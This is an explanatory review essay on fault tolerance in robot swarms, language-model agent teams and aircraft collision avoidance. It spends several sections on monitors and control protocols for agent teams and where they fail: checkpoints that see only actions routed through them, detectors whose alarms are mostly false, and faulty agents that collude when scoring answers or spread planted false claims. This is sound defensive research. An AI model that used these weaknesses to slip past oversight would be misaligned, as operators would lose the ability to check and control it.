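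A robot deposits 40 tokens with each estimate it sends. A program on the blockchain collects a round of estimates, rejects any that are too far from the swarm's current average, and updates the average. Robots with accepted estimates get their deposits back and share the deposits of the rejected robots. In a swarm of 16 with three rejected estimates, the other 13 robots each gain about 9 tokens. A robot that keeps sending bad estimates soon has too few tokens to send more.

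The largest physical test used 24 robots, nine of which always reported 0% when the true figure was 25%. The swarm's median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, while a plain average would have been about 9 points too low. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, the median error stayed below 3 points. The robots could communicate only within about 10 centimetres. In the sparsest test, with eight robots, most robots were usually out of contact with all the others, but they still reached agreement.

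The method cannot work when more than half of the robots are faulty, because a majority controls the shared record. Strobel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could exploit a split network, since faulty robots that are a minority of the whole swarm may be a majority of one part. The payments can also penalise honest robots. In one long simulation, two honest robots sent poor estimates early on and earned much less than the others from then on.

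Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm Oracle*, tested a related design with up to four attackers among 12 physical robots. The robots had to agree on the colour of a marked object. Once reports backed by two-thirds of the staked tokens were in, the token-weighted majority among them decided the colour. With a higher threshold, attackers holding less than a third of the tokens could block every decision by staying silent, while with a lower one they could make up a majority of the reports needed and push through a false decision.

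The attackers sent false reports, stayed silent, did both, or got in the way of other robots. In 200 trials, including some without attackers, the swarm rejected every false proposal that attackers made. One or two attackers delayed agreement by less than 50%, but three or four delayed it much more. Some of these attackers formed a wall in front of the object, which no voting rule can prevent.

The design failed in five of 400 longer simulations, where the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. Every simulation had four attackers, exactly a third of the swarm, so one accidental fault in an honest robot could change a decision. Because tokens determine voting weight, a wrong early decision gives attackers more power over later ones. In the other 395 runs, the same mechanism reduced the attackers' influence, and after about five decisions the average time to agree had fallen from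 6 minutes to 3.7.

### Swarms that new robots can join

These experiments were easier because the swarm's membership was fixed. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) let robots join during the run and found two ways to defeat the 2023 method.

In one experiment, half the robots were faulty from the start. The filter was set to accept only estimates within 10 percentage points of the current average. If half the robots report 0% and the other half report the true 25%, the first average is 12.5%, so the filter rejects the accurate reports. Adding more working robots did not help, because the filter rejected their reports too. By the same arithmetic, it would begin to reject accurate reports once about 40% of the robots reported 0%, which is only slightly above the largest share in the 2023 tests.

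In the other attack, some robots told a smaller lie, always reporting 9 points below the current average, just inside the filter's limit. The filter accepted these reports, which lowered the average and allowed the next false reports to be lower still. Any fixed threshold that attackers can read is vulnerable to this attack.

Zakir and colleagues replaced the filter with a vote. Each robot privately lists the robots it suspects, and the swarm expels any robot that appears on at least half the lists and has at least five votes against it. A newcomer can vote only after it has contributed a set number of estimates. In the hardest test, the swarm began with 12 honest simulated robots, every newcomer was faulty, and each expulsion let in two more.

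When newcomers could vote after one estimate, they expelled honest robots, and the share of faulty robots reached 100%. When they had to contribute ten estimates first, that share still rose as high as 80% but fell below a third by the end. The recovery came in the last 15 minutes, after the researchers had stopped adding faulty robots, so it does not show that the swarm could withstand a continuous influx. Tests with physical robots, which began with eight and allowed at most 24, followed a similar pattern, but the researchers ran each setting only once.

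Voting also excluded some honest robots from the swarm. The robots treated three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, but honest estimates of the same floor also become more alike as the robots gather more data. Copies of one language model would probably cause the same problem, because their honest answers would often match.

A patient attacker could also report honestly until it had the right to vote. Zakir and colleagues argue that judging robots on a longer record would help against this strategy. However, the robots in their tests looked only at recent estimates, and none of the attackers used the strategy.

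## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

The robots in these swarms mostly exchanged numbers, which a short program can average, compare or discard. Language-model agents in a team mostly exchange text, and an agent may build its own work on a mistake it reads in a message. Researchers have tested how a team's organisation affects the spread of mistakes, how well monitors catch them, and whether the agents can reach agreement without a central coordinator.

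### Teams with and without a coordinator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent (the orchestrator) divides up the task and checks the others' results. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate until they settle on an answer. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents exchange messages.

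The researchers tested these five architectures in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. Every configuration had the same tools and the same average budget of 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, so a team could not score higher just by using more computing power.

| Architecture | Average success | Turns per task | Trace-level error amplification |
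|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |

The last column shows trace-level amplification, which Kim and colleagues define as the extra computation caused by coordination failures. They estimate it from the tokens in the traces, or records, of the agents' runs, but the main text of their paper gives no formula. The value of 17.2 for independent agents therefore does not mean that they failed 17.2 times as often as a single agent. The definition also fits independent agents badly, because they don't coordinate and, by the researchers' own count, have no coordination failures.

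A simpler measure is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. Using the averages in the table, this ratio is 63.0/53.4 = 1.18 for independent agents and 53.7/53.4 = 1.01 for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, so architectures differ far less on this task-level measure than in the trace-level figures.

Their breakdown of mistakes is better evidence that a coordinator helps. Agents failed to use information from earlier in the task at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. For logical contradictions, the rates were 16.8% and 9.1%.

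Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how often a configuration would succeed. In cross-validation, it explained about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version using only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. Error amplification was not a significant predictor once the model included the other measures (p = 0.658). The full model was more useful for choosing between architectures, and picked the best one for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

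The best choice depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, since agents could research different aspects of a company in parallel. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, centralised teams lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. Adding agents also tended to reduce success on tasks that a single agent completed more than about 45% of the time. Newer models exceed that rate on more tasks, so the case for using a team may be weaker now than when Kim and colleagues ran their tests.

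### When the coordinator spreads the error

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in a team of agents and counted how many came to rely on it. They put the statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the instructions of the agent that started the work. They repeated the experiment in six popular software frameworks for agent teams.

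The error spread fastest in hub-based teams, where one agent exchanges messages with all the others. Once the hub adopted the notice, it sent the notice to every worker at once, and in one framework most of the team had it by the second step. Teams in which every agent messages every other were nearly as fast, taking three steps or fewer. In chains, the notice moved one agent at a time. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams that had an agent assigned to review the work.

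This seems to contradict the finding that centralised teams contain errors best. But Xie and colleagues also tested what happens when the error starts somewhere else in a hub-based team:

| Framework | Agents affected when the error starts at the hub | Agents affected when it starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

A worker's error could reach the other workers only through the hub, and it usually didn't get past it. That matches the centralised teams of Kim and colleagues, where the orchestrator checks the workers' results before combining them. But an error at the hub reaches every worker directly, with no other agent in between to check it. The two studies also measured different things, since one followed a single planted statement and the other counted ordinary mistakes.

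Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model similar to those for infectious diseases. Let *β* be the chance that an agent takes up the false statement from one other agent in one step. If *k* of the agents that message it already hold the statement, the chance that it takes it up is

1 − (1 − *β*)^*k*

The fitted value of *β* was 0.67 for hub-based teams and 0.37 for teams where everyone messages everyone. A worker that hears the statement only from the hub has a 67% chance of adopting it at each step. When everyone messages everyone, an agent has a 37% chance if one agent repeats the statement and an 84% chance if four do, so the statement spreads more slowly at first and then catches up.

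The model also includes *δ*, the chance that an agent drops the statement in a given step. An error grows at first if *βρ* > *δ*, where *ρ* rises as the agents become more densely connected. In a team of five where everyone messages everyone, *ρ* is 4, so *βρ* is about 1.5, far above the fitted *δ* of 0.025 for such teams. Agents that had adopted the error almost never corrected themselves, so discussion alone was very unlikely to remove it.

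This is a reason to separate the agent that instructs a fleet from the monitor that enforces the rules. Suppose a coordinator tells the four purchasing agents that their shared limit is 10,000 when it is 1,000. If one agent checks with the other three, they will all confirm the wrong figure. A monitor with its own protected copy of the limit would still refuse the purchase that takes the total past 1,000.

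Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder than early ones. They cite the amount of contaminated work the team had produced when someone stepped in, which was 1.0 rounds at step 2 and 3.9 rounds at step 6. This figure would rise with time even if agents accepted late corrections as readily as early ones, but it does show that waiting leaves more work to redo.

### Checking claims before they spread

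To contain such errors, Xie and colleagues built a monitor that holds each message between agents until it has checked it:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through.
3. If a claim contradicts the record, the monitor returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a correction.
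4. If the record does not settle the matter, the monitor either labels the claim as unverified and lets it through, or checks it against a knowledge base with the help of a language model. The operator chooses how often it does the second.

They tested this monitor by planting false claims in three frameworks. Its fastest setting kept the false claim out of the final result in 89% of runs, and its strictest setting did so in 94%. Agents that only reviewed their own output did so in 32%. Successful runs took longer with the monitor, averaging 150 seconds at the fastest setting and 218 at the strictest, compared with 92 for the self-reviewing agents.

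The monitor had to be able to block claims to be effective. When the researchers left detection on but removed the monitor's power to quarantine claims or send them back, it kept the error out in only 3% of runs, about the same as having no monitor. Two other guards in the comparison kept the error out in 79% and 76% of runs, but the team produced a usable, uncontaminated result in only 11% and 16%. These guards kept the error out mostly by stopping the team from completing its work, which is also the risk of a system that fails closed.

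The monitor did worst in the hub-based team, where even the strictest setting kept the error out in only 77% to 93% of runs, depending on how the researchers presented the false claim. In the other two teams, that setting kept the error out in at least 95% of runs.

### Four monitors for whole teams

Other researchers have built monitors for a wider range of failures. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describe monitors that hold an agent's action until they have checked it. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues) and *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describe monitors that work from logs.

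| Monitor | What it sees | Where it sits | Accuracy | Safe cases wrongly flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAgentFlow | all agents' actions and a shared history of the session | at a checkpoint before actions take effect | 94.0% | 7.8% | under 0.5 milliseconds for nearly all rule checks |
| QuadSentinel | actions and messages between agents | between the agents, and between them and their tools | 93.6% and 91.5% on two benchmarks | 3.4% and 2.3% | 33% more running time |
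| LumiMAS | logs of the whole team | beside the team | 75.0% | 26.7% | 0.06 seconds per decision |
| SentinelAgent | logs, arranged as a map of who contacted whom | beside the team | case studies only | – | – |

The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they don't rank the monitors.

**OpenAgentFlow** addresses harm that can't be detected from any single action. In one example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts some of it in a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. The shared checkpoint records where the payroll figures came from and can detect them in the email.

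On 300 constructed cases, OpenAgentFlow decided 282 correctly. AgentSpec, the rule language for single agents, decided 279 correctly when given a shared record of the session. OpenAgentFlow blocked two more attacks and one fewer safe action, a difference too small to show that either is better. More information helped only monitors that had a way to use it. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, decided 262 cases correctly without the session's history and only 220 with it.

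Chen and colleagues also tested OpenAgentFlow on 1,220 cases from an outside benchmark. OpenAgentFlow first applies rules and checks that need less computation, then sends only doubtful or high-risk actions to a language model for a final decision. In this test, it sent 41% of actions to the model. It missed 12 of 352 unsafe actions and wrongly stopped 17 of 868 safe ones. When the same model judged every case directly, it missed 5 unsafe actions but stopped 99 safe ones. An operator who fears a missed attack much more than an interruption might prefer to have the model judge every case.

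The checkpoint uses its own observations, rather than agents' claims, to determine where their data came from. It passed 19 of 20 tests of this kind, including some with forged labels. But it observes only actions that pass through it. If the payroll data had reached the finance agent by another route, the checkpoint might have approved the email.

**QuadSentinel** uses a language model to translate written policies into logical rules before the agents start. As they run, one component tracks relevant facts, such as whether a message contains sensitive information. A second checks the rules against those facts, a third keeps a risk score for each agent, and a referee decides what to block. Because the monitor also reads messages, it can stop a harmful instruction before it reaches the next agent.

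QuadSentinel caught 85% of the harmful cases in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless counterparts. In its two-stage referee, a small model makes the first ruling and a stronger one reviews refusals. With a single-stage referee, QuadSentinel caught every harmful case but also blocked 34% of the harmless ones. To save time, it updates only the facts that seem relevant to the latest event and treats the rest as unchanged, so it may judge an action on out-of-date information. Yang and colleagues also assume that nobody can impersonate an agent or the monitor on the channels between them.

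**LumiMAS** learns what normal work looks like from over 2,000 ordinary runs of each application, then flags runs that differ too much. Its detector does not call a large language model, which makes it about 150 times faster than the fastest language-model judges in the comparison. Its accuracy was 94% when web pages tricked agents into following false instructions, but 48% when someone had tampered with the agents' reference data. Half the test runs were faulty, so 48% is no better than guessing.

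False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real fleet, where most runs are normal. If 10 of every 1,000 runs were faulty, LumiMAS at its average rates would catch about 8 of them and raise about 264 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. Solomon and colleagues add a language model that reviews the alarms and removes about 60% of the false ones, but that would still leave over 100 false alarms.

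**SentinelAgent** compares the path of each task through the team with a library of known attack routes, and uses language models to judge the agents' behaviour and messages. In tests by He and colleagues on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent team, it detected the attacks they had prepared, but two case studies are not enough to estimate an error rate. The email attacks followed the same routes as legitimate replies, so the monitor also had to examine what the agents wrote and which tools they used. The researchers assume that the monitor itself stays uncompromised.

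In the main tests of all these monitors, the monitor kept running and stayed connected to the agents. The tests therefore compare working architectures and do not measure how they degrade when the monitor fails or loses contact. A direct test would cut the link partway through a task, as Kekatos and colleagues did with their simulated swarm, in which a language model assigned the vehicles' tasks.

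The designs suggest what would happen if the monitor failed. OpenAgentFlow and QuadSentinel hold actions for checking, so their operators would have to choose between letting actions through unchecked (failing open) and blocking them (failing closed). If QuadSentinel failed closed, it would also stop the agents from messaging each other. LumiMAS and SentinelAgent work from logs, so the agents would keep running unmonitored.

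### Reaching agreement when some agents are faulty

Agents that have lost their central coordinator might try to agree among themselves, for example on how to share the remaining budget. For ordinary programs, agreement is possible when *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1, where *N* is the number of agents and *B* is the number with Byzantine faults. Four agents can tolerate one faulty member, and 16 can tolerate five.

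Having enough language-model agents does not guarantee that they will agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) reports tests with groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents, built on two small open models. Larger groups agreed more slowly and less often, even when every agent was honest. Mentioning in the instructions that some agents might be faulty also made agreement less likely, and the rate of agreement collapsed when the group included one Byzantine agent.

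*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly reports that agents relying on their instructions alone could fail to agree even when *N* was well above 3*B* + 1. A known algorithm reaches agreement in those cases, so the agents failed because they did not follow a procedure that works, rather than because too few of them were honest. The larger of the two models in *Can AI Agents Agree?* did better, so today's strongest models may do better still. But for a spending limit, it seems safer to let the language models form opinions and have an ordinary program exchange and count the votes.

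Faulty agents are harder to guard against when the team must agree on a piece of text. The W-MSR algorithm protects robots by discarding the largest and smallest values, but written answers have no natural order. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) proposes that, over several rounds, each agent judge how reliable the answers it receives are, filter out the unreliable ones, and refine its own. The method is for tasks with objectively checkable answers. The judging step is probably its weak point, since a model that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognise a wrong solution.

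Another option is to have separate agents score the answers, but the scorers can be faulty too. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes tests with up to nine worker agents and no leader. The researchers made some workers faulty by inserting advertisements and changing numbers in their answers. Faulty scorers then gave those answers 100 points and honest answers zero.

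A simple average does badly against such collusion. Suppose three honest scorers give a correct answer 90 points and a doctored one 40, while two faulty scorers give the correct answer 0 and the doctored one 100. The correct answer averages 54 and the doctored one 64, so the doctored one wins. The median scores are 90 and 40, which put the correct answer first. The median works here because most of the scorers are honest.

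### Agents that each see part of the picture

Honest agents can also fail because each has only some of the information. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, tested this with five agents that had to find a 20-minute meeting slot. Each agent saw only its own calendar and could not reveal all of it. The researchers compared free conversation with two aids: a structured memory of available times and slots the group had already considered, and a fixed protocol in which the agents narrowed the search, proposed slots and voted.

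| Model | Free conversation | With memory | With memory and protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 17% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 22.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 40% | 63.5% |

Every problem had between two and five possible slots, so a simple program with all five calendars would have solved every one, but the agents often failed to combine the information they held. Stronger models would probably do better, though the weakest model here improved from 1% to 42% once its messages had a fixed structure. Local monitors that must check a fleet-wide rule together face much the same problem as these agents. Chu and colleagues did not test any monitors, but their results are a reason to have monitors exchange fixed records, such as running totals, rather than discuss the rule in free text.

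Another MASBench task compared agents with and without communication. Teams of four to eight agents explored a grid, collected resources and took them to warehouses, and each agent saw only the area around it. Agents with a memory but no messages scored between 26 and 53 out of 100, depending on the model. When they could also choose when to send a message and to whom, in a fixed format, they scored between 30 and 62. Teams without messages therefore scored about 85% as high as teams with them.

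Sending more messages did not always help. Qwen-Plus agents that wrote to randomly chosen teammates without a fixed format scored no better than silent ones. When agents decided whether a message was worth sending, every model scored higher and sent at least 28% less text than when its agents messaged teammates at random.

However, the silent teams in this task never had a communication link. An agent that leaves half the map to a teammate and then loses contact may do worse than one that planned to work alone from the start.

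## Air traffic: ground control, onboard collision avoidance and drones

Airliners have a central monitor, the air traffic controller, and most also carry a local monitor that works without the controller. Investigators have reconstructed one collision in which the two gave opposite orders and another in which the local monitor could not advise a manoeuvre. European radar records show how often crews follow the local monitor's advice.

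### The layers

Controllers receive each aircraft's route, altitude and estimated times before it arrives, so they can check whether its path will cross another's. They then follow it on radar and instruct the crew to turn, climb or descend. At the Zurich control centre in 2002, aircraft at the same altitude normally had to stay at least 5 nautical miles (9 kilometres) apart, and a ground computer warned the controller if two were about to come too close. If these measures fail, the onboard Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns the crews and advises them to climb or descend.

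A guide by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, traces the idea of onboard collision avoidance to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. By the early 1970s, manufacturers had built systems that worked in staged encounters. But the FAA and the airlines concluded that these systems would raise too many unnecessary alarms near busy airports, and that pilots would stop trusting them. The systems also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment. TCAS avoids that limitation by using transponders, the radios aircraft already use to answer ground radar.

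### How TCAS detects a threat

A modern transponder broadcasts its aircraft's unique address about once a second. TCAS uses this address to query the aircraft, and the transponder replies with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from the delay before the reply and finds the bearing with a directional antenna. It queries distant aircraft every five seconds and closer ones every second.

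These queries use the same frequencies as ground radar, so too many of them could stop controllers from seeing aircraft on radar. Each TCAS unit therefore broadcasts its presence every 8 to 10 seconds, counts the other units it hears, and reduces its own transmissions as that number rises. This lets the aircraft share the channel without anyone allocating it.

TCAS then estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots (nautical miles per hour) have 10/900 of an hour, or 40 seconds. When the time falls below a first threshold, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory*, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. Below a second threshold it issues a *resolution advisory*, which recommends a manoeuvre. The thresholds depend on altitude:

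| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 feet above the ground | 20 seconds | none |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above the ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350 to 5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

Earlier warnings would give crews more time but cause more false alarms, especially near airports, where aircraft routinely fly close together. TCAS also checks altitude, so two airliners in level flight do not normally trigger an advisory when one crosses 1,000 feet above the other.

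Time alone is a poor test when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft 0.3 nautical miles apart and closing at 10 knots have 108 seconds left by this calculation, but a small turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also applies a minimum distance, which for a resolution advisory at cruising altitude is 1.1 nautical miles, whatever the closing speed.

### How two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

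Before it advises a manoeuvre, TCAS projects both a climb and a descent. It assumes the pilot will react within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It picks the direction that gives more vertical distance when the aircraft are closest, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can. It then normally chooses the mildest manoeuvre that achieves the required separation, which is 300 to 700 feet depending on altitude.

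If both aircraft have TCAS, they also have to avoid choosing the same direction:

1. The first aircraft to classify the other as a threat chooses a direction, say up.
2. It sends the other aircraft a message that rules out an upward manoeuvre.
3. When the second aircraft's TCAS reaches its own threshold, it chooses down.
4. Each aircraft repeats its message every second until its advisory ends.

Occasionally both systems choose at the same moment and pick the same direction. The aircraft with the higher transponder address then reverses its choice. The robots at the one-lane bridge also needed a way to break the tie, but they had to fix in advance which of them would yield. Aircraft can decide when they meet because they have a radio link to each other. Robots that split a control-barrier constraint don't need to exchange messages to do this, since each can slow down.

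If TCAS receives no message from the other aircraft, it chooses a direction as though that aircraft had no TCAS. When the link fails, the two aircraft therefore stop coordinating, but each still gets advice.

The FAA's safety studies concluded that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90% but would also cause a few new ones. TCAS relies on the other aircraft reporting its altitude correctly and not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the advice.

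### Aircraft without TCAS or a transponder

The protection depends on what the other aircraft carries:

| Equipment on the other aircraft | What TCAS can give the crew |
|---|---|
| TCAS II, the version on airliners | traffic advisory and a coordinated manoeuvre |
| Transponder that reports altitude | traffic advisory and a manoeuvre, without coordination |
| Transponder that does not report altitude | traffic advisory only |
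| No working transponder | nothing |

In the last case, the display looks the same as it would if the sky were empty. A crew could be wrong to treat that as an all-clear, so the FAA tells pilots to keep looking out of the window.

TCAS relies less on what others report than many of the monitors in earlier sections do. It measures the distance to other aircraft itself, so a wrong position report cannot distort that measurement. To reduce radio traffic, some units track distant aircraft using the positions those aircraft broadcast, but check the positions with their own queries, once a minute at first and every 10 seconds as an aircraft becomes a possible threat. Every advisory is based on direct measurement except for altitude, which the other aircraft reports.

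### How ACAS X differs

ACAS X is a newer family of systems intended to replace TCAS. Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand and added special cases as problems emerged. For ACAS X, they specified a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties, with a very large penalty for a collision and a smaller one for an unnecessary alert. A computer then worked out the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the results in tables that the aircraft carries. Engineers can change the balance between safety and false alarms by adjusting the penalties, but the quality of the advice depends on how accurate the model is.

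ACAS X can also use more sources of position data. Its versions include ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for larger drones. ACAS Xu can also advise drones to turn. ACAS Xr, for helicopters, was still under development in January 2026, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a presentation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

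### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. They had been on crossing routes at 36,000 feet, under the control of the Zurich centre. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the collision.

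One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. A delayed Airbus was also approaching Friedrichshafen, so the controller had to move between two workstations with different radio frequencies and radar scales.

Technicians modifying the control systems that night had switched the radar to a fallback mode in which the visual conflict alert did not work. Nothing on the screen indicated this, and the controller did not know. An audible alert still worked, but nobody in the control room noticed it when it sounded 32 seconds before the collision.

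The technicians had also switched off the main telephone system for about 11 minutes. The backup was faulty, and the controller gave much of his attention to seven failed attempts to call Friedrichshafen.

Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own radar more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. The BFU could not establish whether either aircraft was listening to that frequency.

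The main events were:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | The conflict alert goes off in Karlsruhe. |
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both aircraft. |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. Both descend. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev, then describes the Boeing as being to its right, when it is to its left. |
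| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not take in the message. |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's crew noticed that TCAS and the controller were giving them opposite instructions. When a copilot said TCAS was advising a climb, the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

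The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS's advice would also have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. Neither the controller nor TCAS had the information to detect this in time. TCAS does not receive the controller's instructions, and the controller could learn of the TCAS advice only from the crews. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report it, and their message overlapped with a call from the Airbus.

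The BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions. It would therefore be unfair to treat the crew's actions simply as disobedience.

### What changed afterwards

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. This is now the established rule. In Switzerland, FOCA's *Resolution advisories* (2025) states that pilots must obey at once, even if the advice contradicts the controller. Under FAA guidance, pilots should also follow the advisory, but may decline if it would endanger the flight or if they can see the other aircraft well enough to stay clear of it.

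Once a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory, the FAA forbids the controller to issue a contrary order. The controller becomes responsible again for keeping that aircraft separated from others only when the manoeuvre is over and the normal distance has been restored, or when the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude.

Giving TCAS priority over the controller makes sense because its data is more recent at short range. It updates every second, whereas the radar picture in Zurich updated every 12 seconds. TCAS also coordinates its advice to the two aircraft, so a crew that follows the controller's order instead disrupts a plan that the controller does not know about.

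Before version 7.1, TCAS could reverse its advice during an encounter, but it performed badly when two aircraft were close in altitude and moving in the same vertical direction, and only one crew was following its advisory. Version 7.1, whose standard regulators approved in 2008, detects this "vertical chase" and can reverse the advice to the complying crew. It also replaced the instruction "Adjust Vertical Speed" with "Level Off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster. *TCAS II version 7.1*, a reference page on the update, also cites a 2011 EU regulation that sets common requirements for airborne collision avoidance.

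Many of the BFU's other recommendations concerned ground control. It asked the Swiss authorities to require at least two controllers on active duty, a visible indication when the conflict alert is unavailable, and telephones that reroute calls automatically when the main system is off. It also asked for a way to send TCAS advisories to controllers automatically. TCAS can now transmit them to ground stations, but controllers see them only if their control centre receives and displays them.

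### How often pilots follow the advice

A clear rule does not ensure that crews comply. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They analysed 1,176 resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and scored the crews' responses in two ways. A summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, gives the overall results:

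| Scoring method | Time after the advisory | Followed correctly | Opposite response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 seconds | 38% | 34% |
| B | 8 seconds | 55% | 1% |
| A | 12 seconds | 55% | 17% |
| B | 12 seconds | 54% | 1% |

The methods differ mainly in how they treat an aircraft that has to change vertical direction. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS advises it to climb. The pilot has five seconds to react, and the expected pull then changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, a pilot who used the full reaction time and pulled as expected is still descending at about 50 feet per minute. A method based only on the direction of flight would count this as an opposite response. Method B accounts for the reaction time, the aircraft's limited acceleration and errors in the radar data.

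Method B also has a separate category for crews that did not noticeably change their vertical speed. This seems fairer, because carrying on as before is a different mistake from manoeuvring towards the danger. Michalski and Drozdowski do not settle which method is better, but under both, only about 55% of responses were correct by 12 seconds.

Some of the remaining crews may have had a good reason, such as a clear view of the other aircraft, but the study did not examine motives. Correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, while incorrect ones reduced it. Airline crews generally complied better than crews of cargo, military and business aircraft.

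In 84% of the encounters, only one of the two aircraft received a resolution advisory, so if that crew does not follow it, the other crew often cannot compensate.

In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 1.4% flew with TCAS out of service for more than five minutes. Rules generally allow an aircraft to fly without working TCAS for up to ten days, but 14 aircraft flew without it on every day of the sample. On another 0.6% of flights, TCAS was in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Crews can easily overlook this setting because nearby aircraft still appear on the display. The system in Zurich also looked normal after it lost its conflict alert.

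Manufacturers can make compliance easier, as Airbus does with a function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews fly the recommended manoeuvre. Airlines can also measure their own crews' responses. IATA, the airline trade association, planned to add Method B to its data service for airlines in 2025.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in its testimony to Congress on the final report. The accident killed 67 people. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes it partly to failures in airspace design and risk management by the FAA and the Army.

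The jet's TCAS worked as designed, but the aircraft was too low for it to advise a manoeuvre. TCAS stops recommending descents when an aircraft is below 1,100 feet above the ground, and stops recommending any manoeuvre below about 1,000 feet. The collision happened at about 300 feet. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that the helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system.

The limit is reasonable because a descent could fly the aircraft into the ground, and frequent alarms on approach would distract crews at a demanding moment. But it also removes the last automatic layer of protection where aircraft fly closest together. The layers above it had already failed that night. A blocked radio transmission kept the helicopter crew from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet, and the crew believed they had the traffic in sight.

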